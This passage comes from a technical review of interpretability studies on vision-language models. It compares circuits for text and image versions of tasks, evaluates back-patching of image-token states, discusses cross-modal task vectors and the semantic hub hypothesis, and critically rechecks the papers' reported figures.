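| Gemma-3-12B | 89.3% / 73.4% | 99.0% / 87.5% | 76.1% / 46.0% | 80.7% / 66.5% | 98.7% / 92.6% |

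Accuracy was higher with text in 13 of the 15 comparisons, and the average gap over all 15 was about 13 percentage points. The two exceptions were Pixtral's results in counting and colour ordering, where it did better with images. Pixtral's image score in counting is still lower than the other two models', so its result there seems to reflect a weakness with lists of words more than a strength with pictures.

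Pixtral also got only about a quarter of the calculations right, whether they were presented as text or as images. Its arithmetic circuits therefore mostly produce wrong answers, and I would give them less weight than the others.

### Larger circuits for images

Nikankin and colleagues estimated the effect of patching every attention head and MLP neuron at every position, counting the same head at two positions as two different components. They ranked the components using three quarters of the prompts, tested circuits of increasing size on the rest, and kept the smallest circuit with a faithfulness above 80%.

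On average, the text circuits contain 7% of the components and the image circuits contain 15%, but the sizes listed for the individual circuits average about 5% and 13%. The image circuit is larger for every model and task except Pixtral's sentiment task, where both circuits contain 20%.

The researchers expected image circuits to be larger because a picture takes up more tokens, and covering them takes more components. This explains why an image circuit would contain more components, but it is less clear why it would contain a larger share of all components, since extra positions also increase the total.

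Some of the difference may come from the search. The paper describes testing every whole percentage, but none of the 30 circuits is between 10% and 20% in size, while eight are exactly 20%. Three of those eight have a faithfulness above 90%, well over the threshold. This suggests that the search took a larger step in that range. If so, some of the image circuits are bigger than they needed to be.

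### Overlap at the data, query and generation positions

Nikankin and colleagues divided each circuit into data, query and generation sub-circuits because patching revealed different patterns of importance in different parts of the prompt.

The question and the last token are easy to match between the two versions, but image prompts contain some extra special tokens, so the positions don't correspond exactly. The researchers mapped the text circuit's positions onto the image prompt and measured the overlap, then did the reverse and averaged the two results.

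Data positions do not correspond in this way, both because the image has more tokens and because its background tokens can carry relevant information. According to *The Dual Mechanisms of Spatial Reasoning in Vision–Language Models* (2026), the image encoder spreads information about the order of objects across all the image tokens, including those outside the objects. The language decoder forms such information at the object tokens, much as it does with text. No word in the text version therefore has the same role as a patch of empty background, which can help a model answer the colour question.

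For the data sub-circuits, the researchers ignored position and compared only which heads and neurons they contained. The table gives the average overlap across models and tasks, normalised so that 0 is chance and 1 is a perfect match, along with the effect of exchanging each part between the text and image circuits:

| Part of the circuit | Normalised overlap | Effect of the exchange on faithfulness |
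|---|---|---|
| Data | Close to 0 | Falls to the level of random components |
| Query | 12% | Little change |
| Generation | 38% | Little change |

The overall overlap is 18%, close to the simple average of the three parts, so the single generation token seems to count as much as the entire image.

The near-zero score at the data positions means that the circuits overlap about as much as chance would produce, but they could still share a fair number of components. Suppose the text version uses 30% of a model's heads and neurons somewhere in the data, and the image version uses 60%. Random selections of those sizes would share 18% of the model's heads and neurons, out of a union of 72%, for an intersection over union (IoU) of 0.25. Real circuits of the same sizes with an IoU of 0.25 would therefore get a normalised score of zero, even though they share 18% of the model's heads and neurons.

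The text and image parts may also share more components at the generation position than the 38% suggests. If the text part has 100 components, the image part has 200 and chance overlap is negligible, an IoU of 0.38 means that the image part contains 83 of the text part's 100 components. An IoU of 0.12 would mean only 32 shared components, so the case for separate components is stronger at the query positions.

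The average overlap gives heads and neurons equal weight, so it may hide a difference between them. An overlap of 12% could be the average of 24% for heads and 0% for neurons. Because heads move information between tokens, that result would suggest that the text and image versions move information from the data to the answer in partly the same way.

### What the exchanges test

When the researchers exchanged the query and generation parts, they kept each borrowed component at its matching position. They couldn't match positions between the text and image versions of the data part, so there they kept the borrowed components active at every data position.

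Nikankin and colleagues conclude that models process the question and generate the answer in functionally equivalent ways in both versions. The finding about the question is limited, because a circuit contains only components whose activity differs between the two halves of a minimal pair. In factual recall, both halves ask the same question about different people, for example Dennis Rodman and another athlete. A component that only interprets the words "What sport" does the same thing in both runs, so patching leaves it out of the circuit.

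The query sub-circuit for this task therefore consists of components that handle information about the athlete at the question's tokens. The ablated components still supply an interpretation of the question, because their values come from a prompt with the same question. The successful exchange shows that the components found for photographs can also pass on information from a name, but it provides little evidence about whether the model uses the same components to understand the question in both versions.

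The experiment shows that the text and image components at the data positions can't replace each other. This is a weaker claim than the paper's conclusion that they have completely different functions. A text component and an image component might both detect a tree, one from the vector for the word "tree" and the other from the image encoder's vectors. They would then have the same role, like the invented heads described earlier that copied grammatical number from English and Spanish nouns, but would still fail when exchanged.

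Circuit size alone is unlikely to explain the failure. Qwen's factual recall circuit contains 2% of components for text and 8% for images, so the text circuit's data part may be too small for a photograph. However, the reported score averages the exchanges in both directions. It could hardly fall to the random baseline unless the image circuit's data part also failed on text, even though that part probably had more components than the one it replaced.

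### Redundancy, and the overlap to expect without a change of modality

Low overlap and a successful exchange together suggest that the model has several redundant sets of components that can carry information from the data to the answer, and that the search found one set for text and another for images. Nikankin and colleagues reach this conclusion.

A model can have several working circuits for the same task even within one modality. Chen and colleagues, who found two indirect-object circuits with an IoU of 4.1%, also collected 20 good circuits for that one text task. The set of edges common to every circuit shrank as they added more. They also found a working circuit of only three edges, but none of the three was essential, because the search could still find other good circuits when any one of them was removed. If a single text task allows this much variety, the text and image circuits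 might differ for reasons that have little to do with images.

Ordinary searches also give varying results. In *Mechanistic Interpretability as Statistical Estimation*, Méloux, Portet and Peyrard (2025) randomly resampled a set of prompts 100 times and traced a circuit from each sample. Circuits for the same task in the same model had an average IoU of only 0.56 across three text tasks and three models. Paraphrasing the prompts changed the circuits less, with an average IoU of 0.80.

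*Demystifying Variance in Circuit Discovery of LLMs* (2026) attributes some of this variation to how a common search method scores edges. An alternative method produced circuits that were at least as stable and about as faithful. But the paper also reports that different templates for a task activate distinct circuits, which is hard to reconcile with the small effect of paraphrasing. Text and image prompts differ far more than two wordings of a sentence do.

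On Makou and colleagues' copying task, two searches on words from the same frequency band produced circuits with an average IoU between 0.39 and 0.80, depending on the model. Using words from different bands lowered the average IoU by only 0.01 to 0.03, so almost all of the difference between two circuits was present even when the kind of input stayed the same.

They also checked which edges a repeated search would find again. All three searches found 57 to 82% of the edges that appeared in the circuits for every condition, but 1 to 2% of the edges that appeared in only one condition's circuits. The same check would be useful here. Components found only in the image circuit would be much better candidates for image-specific components if repeated searches on other pictures kept finding them.

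Nikankin and colleagues' normalised scores correct for chance, but they don't show how much two text circuits for the same task would overlap. If two such circuits scored 0.6 at the query positions, the 0.12 between text and image circuits would be low by comparison, and modality would probably explain most of the difference. If the two text circuits scored only 0.2, modality would explain very little.

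We can't tell from the stability studies which is more likely. They compared edges between components, and the circuits that Méloux and colleagues list for one Llama model have only 3 to 33 edges, so a few changes can alter the IoU a lot. Nikankin and colleagues' circuits include MLP neurons, and Li and Subramani found that few neurons recur from one prompt to the next, so a low score between two text circuits is plausible.

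The prompts may account for some of the difference. In factual recall, Qwen's text circuit comes from 416 prompts, because only names of a certain length in tokens fitted the template. The image circuit comes from 1,265 photographs, each of a different person or landmark, so at least 849 of these don't appear in the text prompts. If the model stores facts about different athletes in different neurons, two sets of names with so little in common might produce different circuits. Using only the people and landmarks that appear in both sets would remove this problem.

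Removing components from the full model would test redundancy more directly. If the text circuit's query part can replace the image circuit's, the model should still answer questions about pictures without the components that only the image circuit uses. It might not, because the exchange tests what components can do in a hybrid circuit, and the full model may not use them that way. When Chen and colleagues removed either of their two indirect-object circuits, accuracy fell to about chance, although most of the other circuit remained.

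### Extra steps in the image versions

Some of the separation at the data positions arises because the image version of a task requires an extra step. The name "Dennis Rodman" identifies the athlete, but with a photograph the model has to recognise him first. In the colour task, the text lists the objects in order, so the third object from the left is third in the list. With a picture, the model has to work out the order from where the objects are. The English past tense task similarly required the model to change the verb's form, while in Chinese it only had to copy the verb.

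The text and image versions are most alike in arithmetic, where the picture shows only a calculation in large type. The data exchange failed on this task too, and Qwen's accuracy was 32 percentage points lower with images. Reading digits from a picture is still an extra step, but there is no scene to interpret or face to recognise. The failed exchange is therefore good evidence that the input format matters even when the content is almost identical.

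All five tasks suit text because a short phrase can contain everything the question requires. Nikankin and colleagues kept them simple because current open models struggle with more complex visual reasoning, and a circuit for a task the model can't do would reveal little. They suggest that future work could use several images, or tasks where a picture should be more useful than words, such as navigating a visual environment. The text circuit might then be larger than the image circuit, since the model would have to work out the layout from a long description.

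The one-word answers also limit the finding about generation. Both versions have to produce the same kind of word at a single token, where I would expect the most sharing. When a model describes a picture in a paragraph, it may keep attending to the image tokens for details, so components specific to images could matter throughout the answer.

### A decoder trained on images from the start

The order of training might explain the separate components. Qwen2-7B-VL's decoder started from the weights of a text-only language model, so it presumably already had circuits for counting words and recalling facts about athletes before it was trained on images. Further training may have added new components for images instead of adapting those circuits.

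Gemma 3's developers trained its decoder on images from the start, but its text and image circuits still overlap little, and exchanging their data parts fails. Nikankin and colleagues conclude that even models trained on both modalities at once develop separate circuits for each. The result shows that a decoder can end up with largely separate components without a text-only training stage.

Comparing Gemma and Qwen doesn't show that the order of training makes no difference, because the models also differ in size, training data and how they handle images. A difference in overlap would be hard to attribute to any one cause, and similar overlap could hide effects that cancel out. A fairer test would train two copies of the same decoder on the same data, one with images from the beginning and one with images added later.

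Gemma's decoder was trained jointly on images and text, but its image tokens still come from a pretrained encoder. Images and text therefore reach the decoder in formats that developed separately, and its early layers may need different components to handle them. A model that learned to process both without a separate image encoder might use more of the same components for both.

Early training on images also did not give Gemma similar accuracy on the text and image versions of tasks. The gap averaged nearly 16 percentage points, compared with about 13 for Qwen and 10 for Pixtral.

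## Why image processing lags, and what moving late states earlier achieves

Text and image circuits can exchange their query and generation parts but not their data parts, so Nikankin and colleagues looked for the cause of the accuracy gap in the image tokens. They hypothesize that image tokens gradually come to resemble the tokens of a text with the same content over successive layers, but only after the model has moved information from them to the question tokens and the last token.

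Suppose a model has to count the bananas in a picture, and information moves from the image tokens to the question tokens mainly in layers 10 to 15. If the image tokens that show a banana don't resemble the word "banana" until layer 20, the question tokens receive an earlier representation, which the rest of the circuit may handle less well. In the text version of the task, the model has the word from the start.

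### Measuring the resemblance

For each picture, Nikankin and colleagues also ran the model on the matching text. At every layer, they compared each image token's state with the states of all the text's data tokens and kept the highest cosine similarity. They then averaged these values over the image tokens:

$$S^l=\frac{1}{|V|}\sum_{i\in V}\max_{j\in T}\cos\left(v_i^l,t_j^l\right)$$

Here $V$ is the set of image tokens, $T$ is the set of text tokens, and $v_i^l$ and $t_j^l$ are their states after layer $l$. Suppose the text has two tokens with states (1, 0) and (0, 1), and the image has two with states (3, 4) and (−4, 3). The first image token's similarities to the two text tokens are 0.6 and 0.8, and the second's are −0.8 and 0.6. The score is the average of 0.8 and 0.6, or 0.7.

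The score increased with depth in all three models, though at different rates. Gemma's image tokens closely resembled text through most of the layers. This fits poorly with the hypothesis, because Gemma also had the largest average gap between its text and image accuracy.

The score also doesn't require an image token to match the right word. A patch that shows a tree could score high for resembling "cup". Comparing each picture with a text about something else would show how much of the increase depends on the content, but Nikankin and colleagues don't report this comparison.

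### Back-patching

If the useful states appear too late, moving them to an earlier layer should help. Back-patching does this by copying a token's state from a later layer into an earlier layer of a second run on the same prompt. The best setting for Qwen on the colour ordering task used layer 18 as the source and layer 15 as the destination:

1. Run the model on the picture and the question, and store the state of every image token after layer 18.
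2. Start a second run on the same prompt.
3. After layer 15 of the second run, replace the state of every image token with its stored state. Leave the question tokens and the last token unchanged.
4. Continue the run from layer 16 and read off the answer.

From layer 16 on, the question tokens read image states that are normally available only three layers later. The image tokens also pass through layers 16 to 18 a second time, so they get more processing. In other settings, the researchers patched three or five neighbouring layers at once.

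The patch can't give away the answer, because the image tokens come before the question and contain nothing about it.

### The gains

Averaged over three models and five tasks, back-patching raised accuracy on the image versions by 4.6 percentage points. The table compares the gains with the original gaps (text accuracy minus image accuracy) for four of the tasks:

| Task | Qwen2-7B-VL: gap / gain | Pixtral-12B: gap / gain | Gemma-3-12B: gap / gain |
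|---|---|---|---|
| Counting | 8.4 / 4.2 | −16.8 / 1.3 | 15.9 / 2.9 |
| Colour ordering | 12.6 / 0.6 | −3.2 / 4.0 | 30.1 / 1.5 |
| Factual recall | 5.4 / 0.3 | 38.4 / 2.4 | 14.2 / 1.8 |
| Sentiment | 4.8 / 2.1 | 28.6 / 17.8 | 6.1 / 5.5 |

For the overall average to be 4.6, the gains in arithmetic must have averaged about eight points.

Nikankin and colleagues say that the patch closes about 32% of the gap. Dividing the total gain by the total gap gives about 36% with Pixtral's counting and colour ordering tasks included, and 30% without them. On those two tasks, the model already did better with images, and the patch increased its lead.

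The gains also vary widely. Pixtral's 17.8-point gain on the sentiment task is about a quarter of the total, and the average without it is about 3.7 points. The patch did little to close some of the largest gaps. Gemma was 30 points worse at colour ordering with images than with text, and the patch recovered only 1.5 of those points.

Nikankin and colleagues also tried back-patching on VQAv2, a standard set of questions about pictures. On 3,000 questions, accuracy rose from 65.0% to 68.2% for Qwen, from 62.2% to 66.2% for Pixtral and from 65.7% to 70.3% for Gemma, so the method works beyond their own five tasks. But these questions have no text versions, so the result doesn't show whether back-patching makes the model treat pictures more like text.

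The researchers repeated the patch up to ten times, each time letting the run continue to the source layer and copying the new states back to the destination. A second patch lowered accuracy in every combination of model and task but one, and each further repetition lowered it again. They suggest that the states become less and less like anything the model encountered in training. This is plausible, but they had also chosen the layers that worked best for a single patch, so a second patch was likely to look worse.

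### Choosing the layers

Nikankin and colleagues tried many combinations of layers and reported the best one for each model and task. They say they took the source layer from the second half of the model and the destination layer from the first half. Qwen has 28 layers, which allows 195 pairs, or up to 585 settings with the three window sizes. Gemma has 48 layers, which allows up to 1,725 settings.

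Seven of the 15 best settings fall outside the stated range, so the search must have been wider. For example, the best source for Qwen in both arithmetic and factual recall was layer 11 of 28, and a state from the first half of the model is hard to call late.

The paper doesn't describe using separate sets of prompts to choose the layers and to measure the gain. If the researchers used the same prompts for both, the gains are probably too high. Suppose a patch changes the model's answers to ten of 245 pictures, and each change is as likely to spoil a right answer as to fix a wrong one. The chance that at least nine of the ten changes are fixes is about 1%. Among 100 unrelated settings that do nothing useful, we should therefore expect about one to gain at least eight answers, or 3.3 percentage points. Neighbouring layers tend to give similar results, which makes chance gains like this rarer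 than in the example, but the real search covered many more than 100 settings.

The sentiment task had 245 pictures, so Qwen's gain of 2.1 points could easily be luck, but Pixtral's gain of 17.8 points can't be. Luck also probably doesn't explain the VQAv2 results, though the search for the best setting seems to have used the same 3,000 questions. If 1,000 unrelated settings each changed 300 answers at random, the best would typically gain about 1.9 points, less than any of the three models gained.

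The best layers also differed a lot between tasks. In Gemma, the best patch went from layer 36 to layer 5 for counting and from layer 34 to layer 24 for colour ordering. The method requires no training, but finding the right layers for each task needs questions with known answers.

### More text-like states, or just more processing?

Back-patching sends the image tokens through some layers twice, so the extra processing might explain the gains. To check this, Nikankin and colleagues back-patched the data tokens in the text versions of the tasks. These tokens are already text, so any gain would have to come from the extra processing. The gain was smaller for text than for images in roughly 79% of cases.

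This control is weaker than it looks because text accuracy was often already close to 100%. Pixtral answered 98.3% of the text sentiment questions correctly, so it could gain at most 1.7 points on text, compared with the 17.8 it gained on images. In arithmetic, Qwen and Gemma could each gain at most one point on text. The largest image gains were in sentiment and arithmetic, where text accuracy had the least room to rise.

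The 79% also covers all the layer pairs the researchers compared, including those that did not improve accuracy. So a pair that lowered accuracy by two points on images and five on text would count in favour of the hypothesis.

Extra processing might also help pictures more than text for reasons unrelated to any resemblance between them, such as needing more layers to separate overlapping objects. A more direct test would check, across many pairs of layers, whether the patches that made image tokens more text-like also improved accuracy the most. Gemma's results offer some support for a link between resemblance and accuracy, since its largest gains came from patching into layers 3 and 5, where its image tokens resembled text least.

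Factual recall was the main exception. With Qwen and Gemma, text gained more than images in over half of the comparisons, and no model gained more than 2.4 points on images. Yet this task should suit the hypothesis, because recognising the athlete sooner ought to leave more layers for recalling the fact. Nikankin and colleagues suggest that the model may need more processing at the question tokens to identify the person. Another possibility is that the image tokens come to resemble words such as "man" and "basketball" but never represent the person's identity.

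### Two routes from a picture to the answer

The late-alignment hypothesis assumes that later tokens read from the image before it has been fully processed, which may be true only for some tasks. Salazar, Frank and colleagues (2026), in *Pathways of Visual Information Flow in Vision-Language Models*, looked for the tokens that carry visual information to the answer. They worked mainly with Qwen3-VL-4B, a newer and smaller relative of Qwen2-7B-VL, and repeated the main experiments with two other model families and with larger Qwen3 models.

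The researchers used three tasks: naming an object, saying where one object is relative to another, and saying where an object is in the picture. Each task had a version with simple coloured shapes and one with natural images. The two prompts in each pair had the same question but different pictures, so the correct answers differed. The researchers copied the states of the image tokens, the question tokens or the last token from one run into the other. They then used the probability of the other picture's answer to measure how much of the difference between the two runs the copying recovered.

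When they patched the question tokens at every layer, those tokens held information from one picture while the image tokens still held the other. The model's answer shows which of the two it relied on:

| Task | Pictures | Answer follows the question tokens | Answer follows the image tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| Naming an object | Shapes | 0% | 100% |
| Naming an object | Natural | 3.3% | 96.7% |
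| Relative position | Shapes | 98.0% | 2.0% |
| Relative position | Natural | 91.4% | 8.6% |
| Position in the picture | Shapes | 0% | 100% |
| Position in the picture | Natural | 89.9% | 10.1% |

When the model named an object, the last token read directly from the image tokens in the later layers. For questions about relative position, the question tokens collected the information from the image tokens in the middle layers, and the last token then read it from the question tokens. After this transfer, patching the image tokens no longer affected the answer. For questions about an object's position in the picture, the model used the direct route for shapes and the route through the question tokens for natural images.

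The wording of the question could also change the route. When the researchers added a list of possible answers, the question tokens began to carry information about the object's name. Paraphrases that kept the same task and answer format didn't have this effect.

Salazar and colleagues' results suggest that back-patching should help more with tasks that use the route through the question, though they did not test this. On that route, anything the image tokens develop after the middle layers comes too late to help. On the direct route, the last token reads from the image tokens in the later layers, when they should already resemble text.

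The gains that Nikankin and colleagues report only partly fit this prediction. Gains were small on the factual recall questions, which ask the model to recognise someone without listing possible answers, so the model probably uses the direct route. Gains were larger on the sentiment question, which lists its options ("happy, sad, or neutral") and so should favour the route through the question. The colour ordering task doesn't fit, because it depends on relative position but gained little, except in Pixtral. The two studies used different models, so running both experiments on the same model would be a better test.

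Salazar and colleagues also found that the model can answer from the question-token states even in tasks where it normally doesn't use them. When they replaced the picture with random noise and copied in those states from a run with the real picture, the model still chose the right answer at least 81.9% of the time in every task. Blocking the last token's attention to the image had almost no effect on accuracy, even for naming objects.

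This matters for back-patching, which is also an intervention. It may improve an answer by making the model use a route it otherwise wouldn't, and the improvement then wouldn't explain the original error. Small gains can also have other causes. When Salazar and colleagues stopped the last token from attending to the image, accuracy on positions in natural images rose by 3.6 points. That is not far below the average gain from back-patching, even though the change didn't make the image tokens more like text. They suggest the direct route can sometimes add noise.

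However, they patched only between pairs of pictures that the model got right, so the routes they describe are the ones that lead to correct answers. The late-alignment hypothesis is supposed to explain mistakes.

### Do image tokens change at all?

Shanbhag, Mandala and colleagues (2026), in *Process then Retrieve*, offer a different explanation for the gap. They argue that image tokens are already rich in meaning when they reach the language model, because an image encoder has processed them. A text token starts out as little more than a word's entry in a table. On their account, the early layers therefore process mainly the text, and later layers process the image.

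In both explanations, the model integrates images late, but for different reasons. Nikankin and colleagues say the image tokens need many layers to become useful, while Shanbhag and colleagues say the tokens change little and the rest of the model is slow to use them. If the second explanation is right, back-patching shouldn't achieve much, since it would replace a state with a nearly identical one.

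A rising similarity score can't distinguish the two. Suppose an image token's state is (0, 1) at every layer, while the matching text token's state moves from (1, 0) to (0, 1). Their similarity rises from 0 to 1 even though the image token never changes. Shanbhag and colleagues cite a study that found a similar pattern, with image tokens at the first layer resembling text tokens from later layers more than those from early layers.

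Their main evidence that image tokens hardly change comes from running 100 to 200 captioned pictures through PaliGemma-3B, an 18-layer model. The image tokens' states stayed very similar from one layer to the next, with a cosine similarity still about 0.91 in the later layers. But small changes can add up. If the similarity between neighbouring layers were 0.97 and each change went in a new direction, the similarity between the first and last layers would be only about 0.6.

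They also copied states from layers 2–4 into layers 15–17 and used KL divergence to measure how much the model's prediction changed. The average divergence was 0.20 for image tokens and 34.23 for text tokens. They conclude that image representations undergo little or no transformation, while text depends on continuous refinement.

The comparison was bound to produce a large difference. The text tokens include the last token, and the model computes its answer from that token's final state, so overwriting it with a state from layer 4 would ruin almost any prediction. The final states of the image tokens, in contrast, have no effect on the answer. Only the last two layers could use the patched image states, so a small effect might just mean that the model had already extracted the image information needed for the answer.

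They also found that copying the early image states into the middle layers changed the prediction more than the late patch did, with an average KL divergence of 0.89. If the model used the picture mainly at the end, the late patch should have had the larger effect. The result fits the account of Nikankin and colleagues better, because it suggests that image states change in ways that matter and that information from them reaches other tokens before the final layers.

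Shanbhag and colleagues also report that the last token gives each image token much less attention than it gives each text token until the final layers. But the picture has 1,024 tokens, so an average weight of 0.0009, near the top of the range they give for most layers, adds up to about 92% of the last token's attention. Their peak value of 0.0013 would add up to 133%, which is impossible if the average includes every image token.

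In a further test, they removed the attention heads that focused most on the picture. With 20 heads removed, the share of captions that another model judged accurate fell from 83% to 66%, while the share of questions answered correctly stayed at 68%. The heads seem to matter for describing pictures, but the test offers no evidence that they matter for answering questions.

To test their explanation more directly, Shanbhag and colleagues chose eight words from each caption, found the image token most similar to each word at the model's input, and replaced it with the word's own vector. The replaced positions received more attention at every depth. They argue that the meaning stayed the same, so the model must have responded to the change from image to text. But they describe image and text vectors as nearly orthogonal at the input, so the closest image token may have had little to do with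 the word. They also didn't measure whether the model answered better, so the experiment can't link attention to the accuracy gap.

PaliGemma may not be a good guide to the models that Nikankin and colleagues studied either. Its image tokens can attend to the text, so their states may depend on the question. Shanbhag and colleagues found that image tokens in Qwen2-VL-2B did not attend to the text, as expected in a model where the image comes first and tokens can't attend to later ones. Qwen2-VL-2B is a smaller version of a model in which back-patching worked, so running both experiments on it would show whether its image states change enough for the patch to have an effect.

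## Patching task information between text and image prompts

Back-patching gives the rest of the model earlier access to a picture's content, but the model must also identify the task. For a picture of the French flag, the task might be to name the country or its capital. Researchers have patched task information between text and image prompts to test whether a vision-language model represents a task the same way in both.

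### One vector for a whole task

A prompt can specify a task through examples alone. After "Greece: Athens" and "Peru: Lima", a model should continue "Canada:" with "Ottawa" without being told to name capitals. The model has to infer the task from the examples, and its state at the last token, the colon before the answer, comes to summarize that task. This state, taken from a middle layer, is called a task vector. An instruction such as "The capital city of the country:" also produces a task vector.

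Luo, Darrell and Bar (2025), in *Vision-Language Models Create Cross-Modal Task Representations*, took task vectors from text and patched them into prompts with pictures. They used six tasks: giving a country's capital or currency, an animal's Latin name or the word for its young, and a food's colour or flavour. To transfer the capital task, they

1. ran the model on five text examples, such as "Greece: Athens", and stored the state at the last colon after a middle layer;
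2. started a second run on a prompt with a flag and no examples or instruction;
3. replaced the state at the matching colon, after the same layer, with the stored one;
4. let the run continue and compared the first token of the answer with the right one.

Given only a picture for France, the model Idefics2 answered "France". When the text examples came before the picture, it still answered "France" and then began to copy their layout. With the patch, it answered "Paris".

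Luo and colleagues also used the logit lens to follow the last token through Idefics2's 32 layers when the prompt contained examples. In roughly the first half of the layers, the prediction was the token for the colon. In the next 40%, it was a word describing the task, such as "headquarters" or "cities", and in the last 10% it was a particular city, such as "Rome". The predictions went through the same three stages whether the examples used flags or country names.

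At layer 23, the task vectors grouped by task, whether they came from text or images, and only the two food tasks overlapped. At the same layer, the states of inputs such as country names and flags grouped by modality instead. These groups come from t-SNE, which plots vectors with thousands of coordinates in two dimensions and can distort distances, so the patching results are better evidence.

### How well the vectors transfer

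The table gives the average accuracy on picture queries. Always giving the most common answer would score 14%.

| Model | Text examples in the prompt | Vector from text examples | Picture examples in the prompt | Vector from picture examples |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaVA-v1.5 | 18% | 32% | not tested | not tested |
| Mantis-Fuyu | 9% | 31% | 18% | 20% |
| Idefics2 | 18% | 51% | 43% | 31% |

Luo and colleagues chose the layer for each model on 30 examples per task and measured accuracy on 100 others, so the gains don't come from picking the layer that happened to score best on the test questions.

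Transfer was weaker than average on some tasks. In LLaVA, the vectors for animal young and food flavour did no better than always giving the most common answer. In Idefics2, the text vector's advantage over picture examples in the prompt came entirely from the animal young task, where it scored 62% and the picture examples scored 12%. On the other five tasks, the text vector averaged 48% and the picture examples 49%. In Mantis-Fuyu, the text vector did better than picture examples on all six tasks.

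The models mostly failed to apply text examples in the prompt to a picture, which also makes the vector look unusually powerful. On three tasks built from real photographs, such as saying what a man is holding, Idefics2 handled text examples much better. Its accuracy was 63% with the examples in the prompt and 69% with the vector. These examples were long descriptions of scenes, so they resembled the photographs more than a country's name resembles its flag.

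Vectors from pictures also worked on text queries. For Idefics2, the four combinations were:

| Examples that supplied the vector | Query | Capitals | Average of six tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Text | Text | 97% | 65% |
| Text | Picture | 61% | 51% |
| Pictures | Text | 81% | 42% |
| Pictures | Picture | 58% | 31% |

Text examples gave better task vectors than image examples for both text and image queries. Luo and colleagues suggest that image examples add noise because the model must recognise each flag or animal before it can infer the task. With the same vector for capitals, accuracy was 36 percentage points lower when the model had to identify a country by its flag instead of its name, so much of the gap between text and images remains even when the task vector is shared.

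LLaVA and Idefics2 started from language models that had never processed an image. Luo and colleagues ran the text examples through those original models and patched the resulting vectors into the vision-language versions. Accuracy on pictures was 37% for LLaVA and 52% for Idefics2, slightly higher than with the models' own vectors. At least in these two models, the format of the task vector seems to predate training on images, and the later training preserved it. Text vectors also transferred to pictures in Mantis-Fuyu, which was trained on text and images together, with no separate pretrained image encoder.

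A vector can replace a task already in the prompt. Luo and colleagues gave Idefics2 prompts that asked one question about a picture and patched in a vector for a different question. The model tried to answer the second question 36% of the time, compared with 9% when that question was in the system prompt (the general instructions at the start). Another model judged which question each answer addressed, so these figures don't measure whether the answers were right.

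*Can Linguistic Reasoning Vectors Enhance Multimodal Reasoning Ability?* (2026) applied a similar idea to harder questions. Vectors from text-only mathematics and common-sense problems raised the average score on three sets of questions about pictures from 66.6 to 68.3 for Qwen2.5-VL and from 67.8 to 69.0 for InternVL2.5. The gains are small, and the vectors might encourage careful reasoning in general without encoding a particular task.

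### The semantic hub hypothesis

Text and image prompts can produce similar task vectors, which summarize what the model should do. In *The Semantic Hub Hypothesis*, Wu, Yu and colleagues (2024) propose more broadly that a model's middle layers represent inputs with similar meanings near one another, whether the inputs are English, Chinese, computer code, pictures or sounds. The name comes from a neuroscience theory that one region of the brain integrates information from separate areas, such as those for sight and hearing.

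If $M(w)$ is the model's state for an input $w$, the hypothesis predicts that

$$\mathrm{sim}(M(w_1),M(w_2))>\mathrm{sim}(M(w_1),M(u_2))$$

where $w_1$ and $w_2$ mean the same thing in two forms and $u_2$ is an unrelated input in the same form as $w_2$. This held for translated sentences and for 1,000 pictures and their captions. It is a modest requirement, because a picture can be closer to its own caption than to other captions and still be far from all of them. Wu and colleagues also gave the model LLaVA plain red, green, blue and black images. In the middle layers, the logit lens ranked the right colour word first for up to just over 20% of the image tokens.

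Researchers also tested whether changing a model's internal states using English words affects how it handles other inputs. Adding the difference between the states for "Good" and "Bad" made Llama-3's continuations of Spanish and Chinese texts more positive, and the English words worked about as well as Spanish or Chinese ones.

In arithmetic, Wu and colleagues changed the state at the last plus sign in prompts such as "4=1+", using the difference between the English words "three" and "two". At the best strength, the models wrote "4=1+2+1" or its equivalent in over 90% of cases. Wu and colleagues take the extra "+1" as a sign that the change affected the models' reasoning. But once "2" is in the text, a model that completes equations would probably add "+1" anyway. Typing "4=1+2" into the prompt would show how often the models add "+1" without the change.

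For pictures, they used Chameleon-7B, a model trained on images and text together. They showed it two colours in one image and, from a chosen layer onwards, replaced every state at one colour's positions with a vector made from the words for a new colour and the old one. They asked the model which two colours the image contained. If they changed red to green in a picture of red and blue, for example, the model had to answer "green and blue". Patching from the best layer onwards succeeded in over 80% of 48 cases. Requiring the model to name the unchanged colour too is a good control, because a patch that simply made the model say "green" could have affected both answers.

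The experiment shows that later tokens can use the colour information in a word's vector at an image position. Because the patch replaced the image states completely, it can't show that the model normally represents red in a picture the same way. The sound experiment avoids part of this problem by adding a vector to the existing states. Wu and colleagues played 1,000 animal sounds to SALMONN, a model for sound and text, and asked whether each animal was a mammal. They then took the vector for a new animal's name, subtracted the vector for the original animal's name, and added the result to the model's states. This shifted the model's output towards the answer for the new animal. The model couldn't succeed by repeating the new animal's name, because the answer was "yes" or "no".

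Two directions can also have similar effects when their cosine similarity is low. *Do Emotion Concepts Generalize Across Sources, Modalities, and Architectures in Vision-Language Models?* (2026) found a similarity of only about 0.25 between emotion directions derived from text and those derived from two sets of images in Qwen3-VL. Yet adding a text direction at the image tokens raised the log-probability of the matching emotion by 6.07 on one set and 4.77 on the other, close to the effect of the image directions. Random directions in a space with thousands of dimensions would have a much lower similarity, so the shared part may be enough to produce the effect. By contrast, Bogdanov and Huang found that similar representations in different languages often weren't interchangeable.

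### Text that changes how a model represents a picture

In most of the image experiments described so far, the picture came before the question, so the question couldn't affect the image tokens. In *Linguistic Context Recodes Visual Representations in Vision-Language Models*, Song, Lepori and Pavlick (2026) put the question first. They studied Qwen2.5-VL-7B and InternVL3-8B using pictures of simple coloured shapes, with each shape covering a block of 16 image tokens.

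They first trained a classifier to predict from a shape's image tokens whether the question was about that shape. In Qwen, its accuracy was near 50% in the early layers and peaked in the middle to late ones. Accuracy stayed at chance when the preceding text was empty, described every shape in the picture, or described shapes that weren't there. The image tokens therefore encode which objects are relevant to the question, not just which ones the text mentions.

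To test whether the model uses this information, Song and colleagues took a shape's states when the question was about it and subtracted its states when the question wasn't. They averaged the differences over many images to get a "reference" direction. Suppose the question is "How many green shapes are there?" and the picture contains one green shape and a blue cross. Adding the direction to the blue cross's tokens can change the answer from 1 to 2.

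This kind of intervention succeeded about 60% of the time for counting and nearly always for yes-or-no questions and questions about relative position. The researchers used only questions that Qwen had answered correctly. Directions from one task mostly worked on the others, but the direction from position questions transferred poorly to counting. Directions from the simple shapes also worked on 100 photographs.

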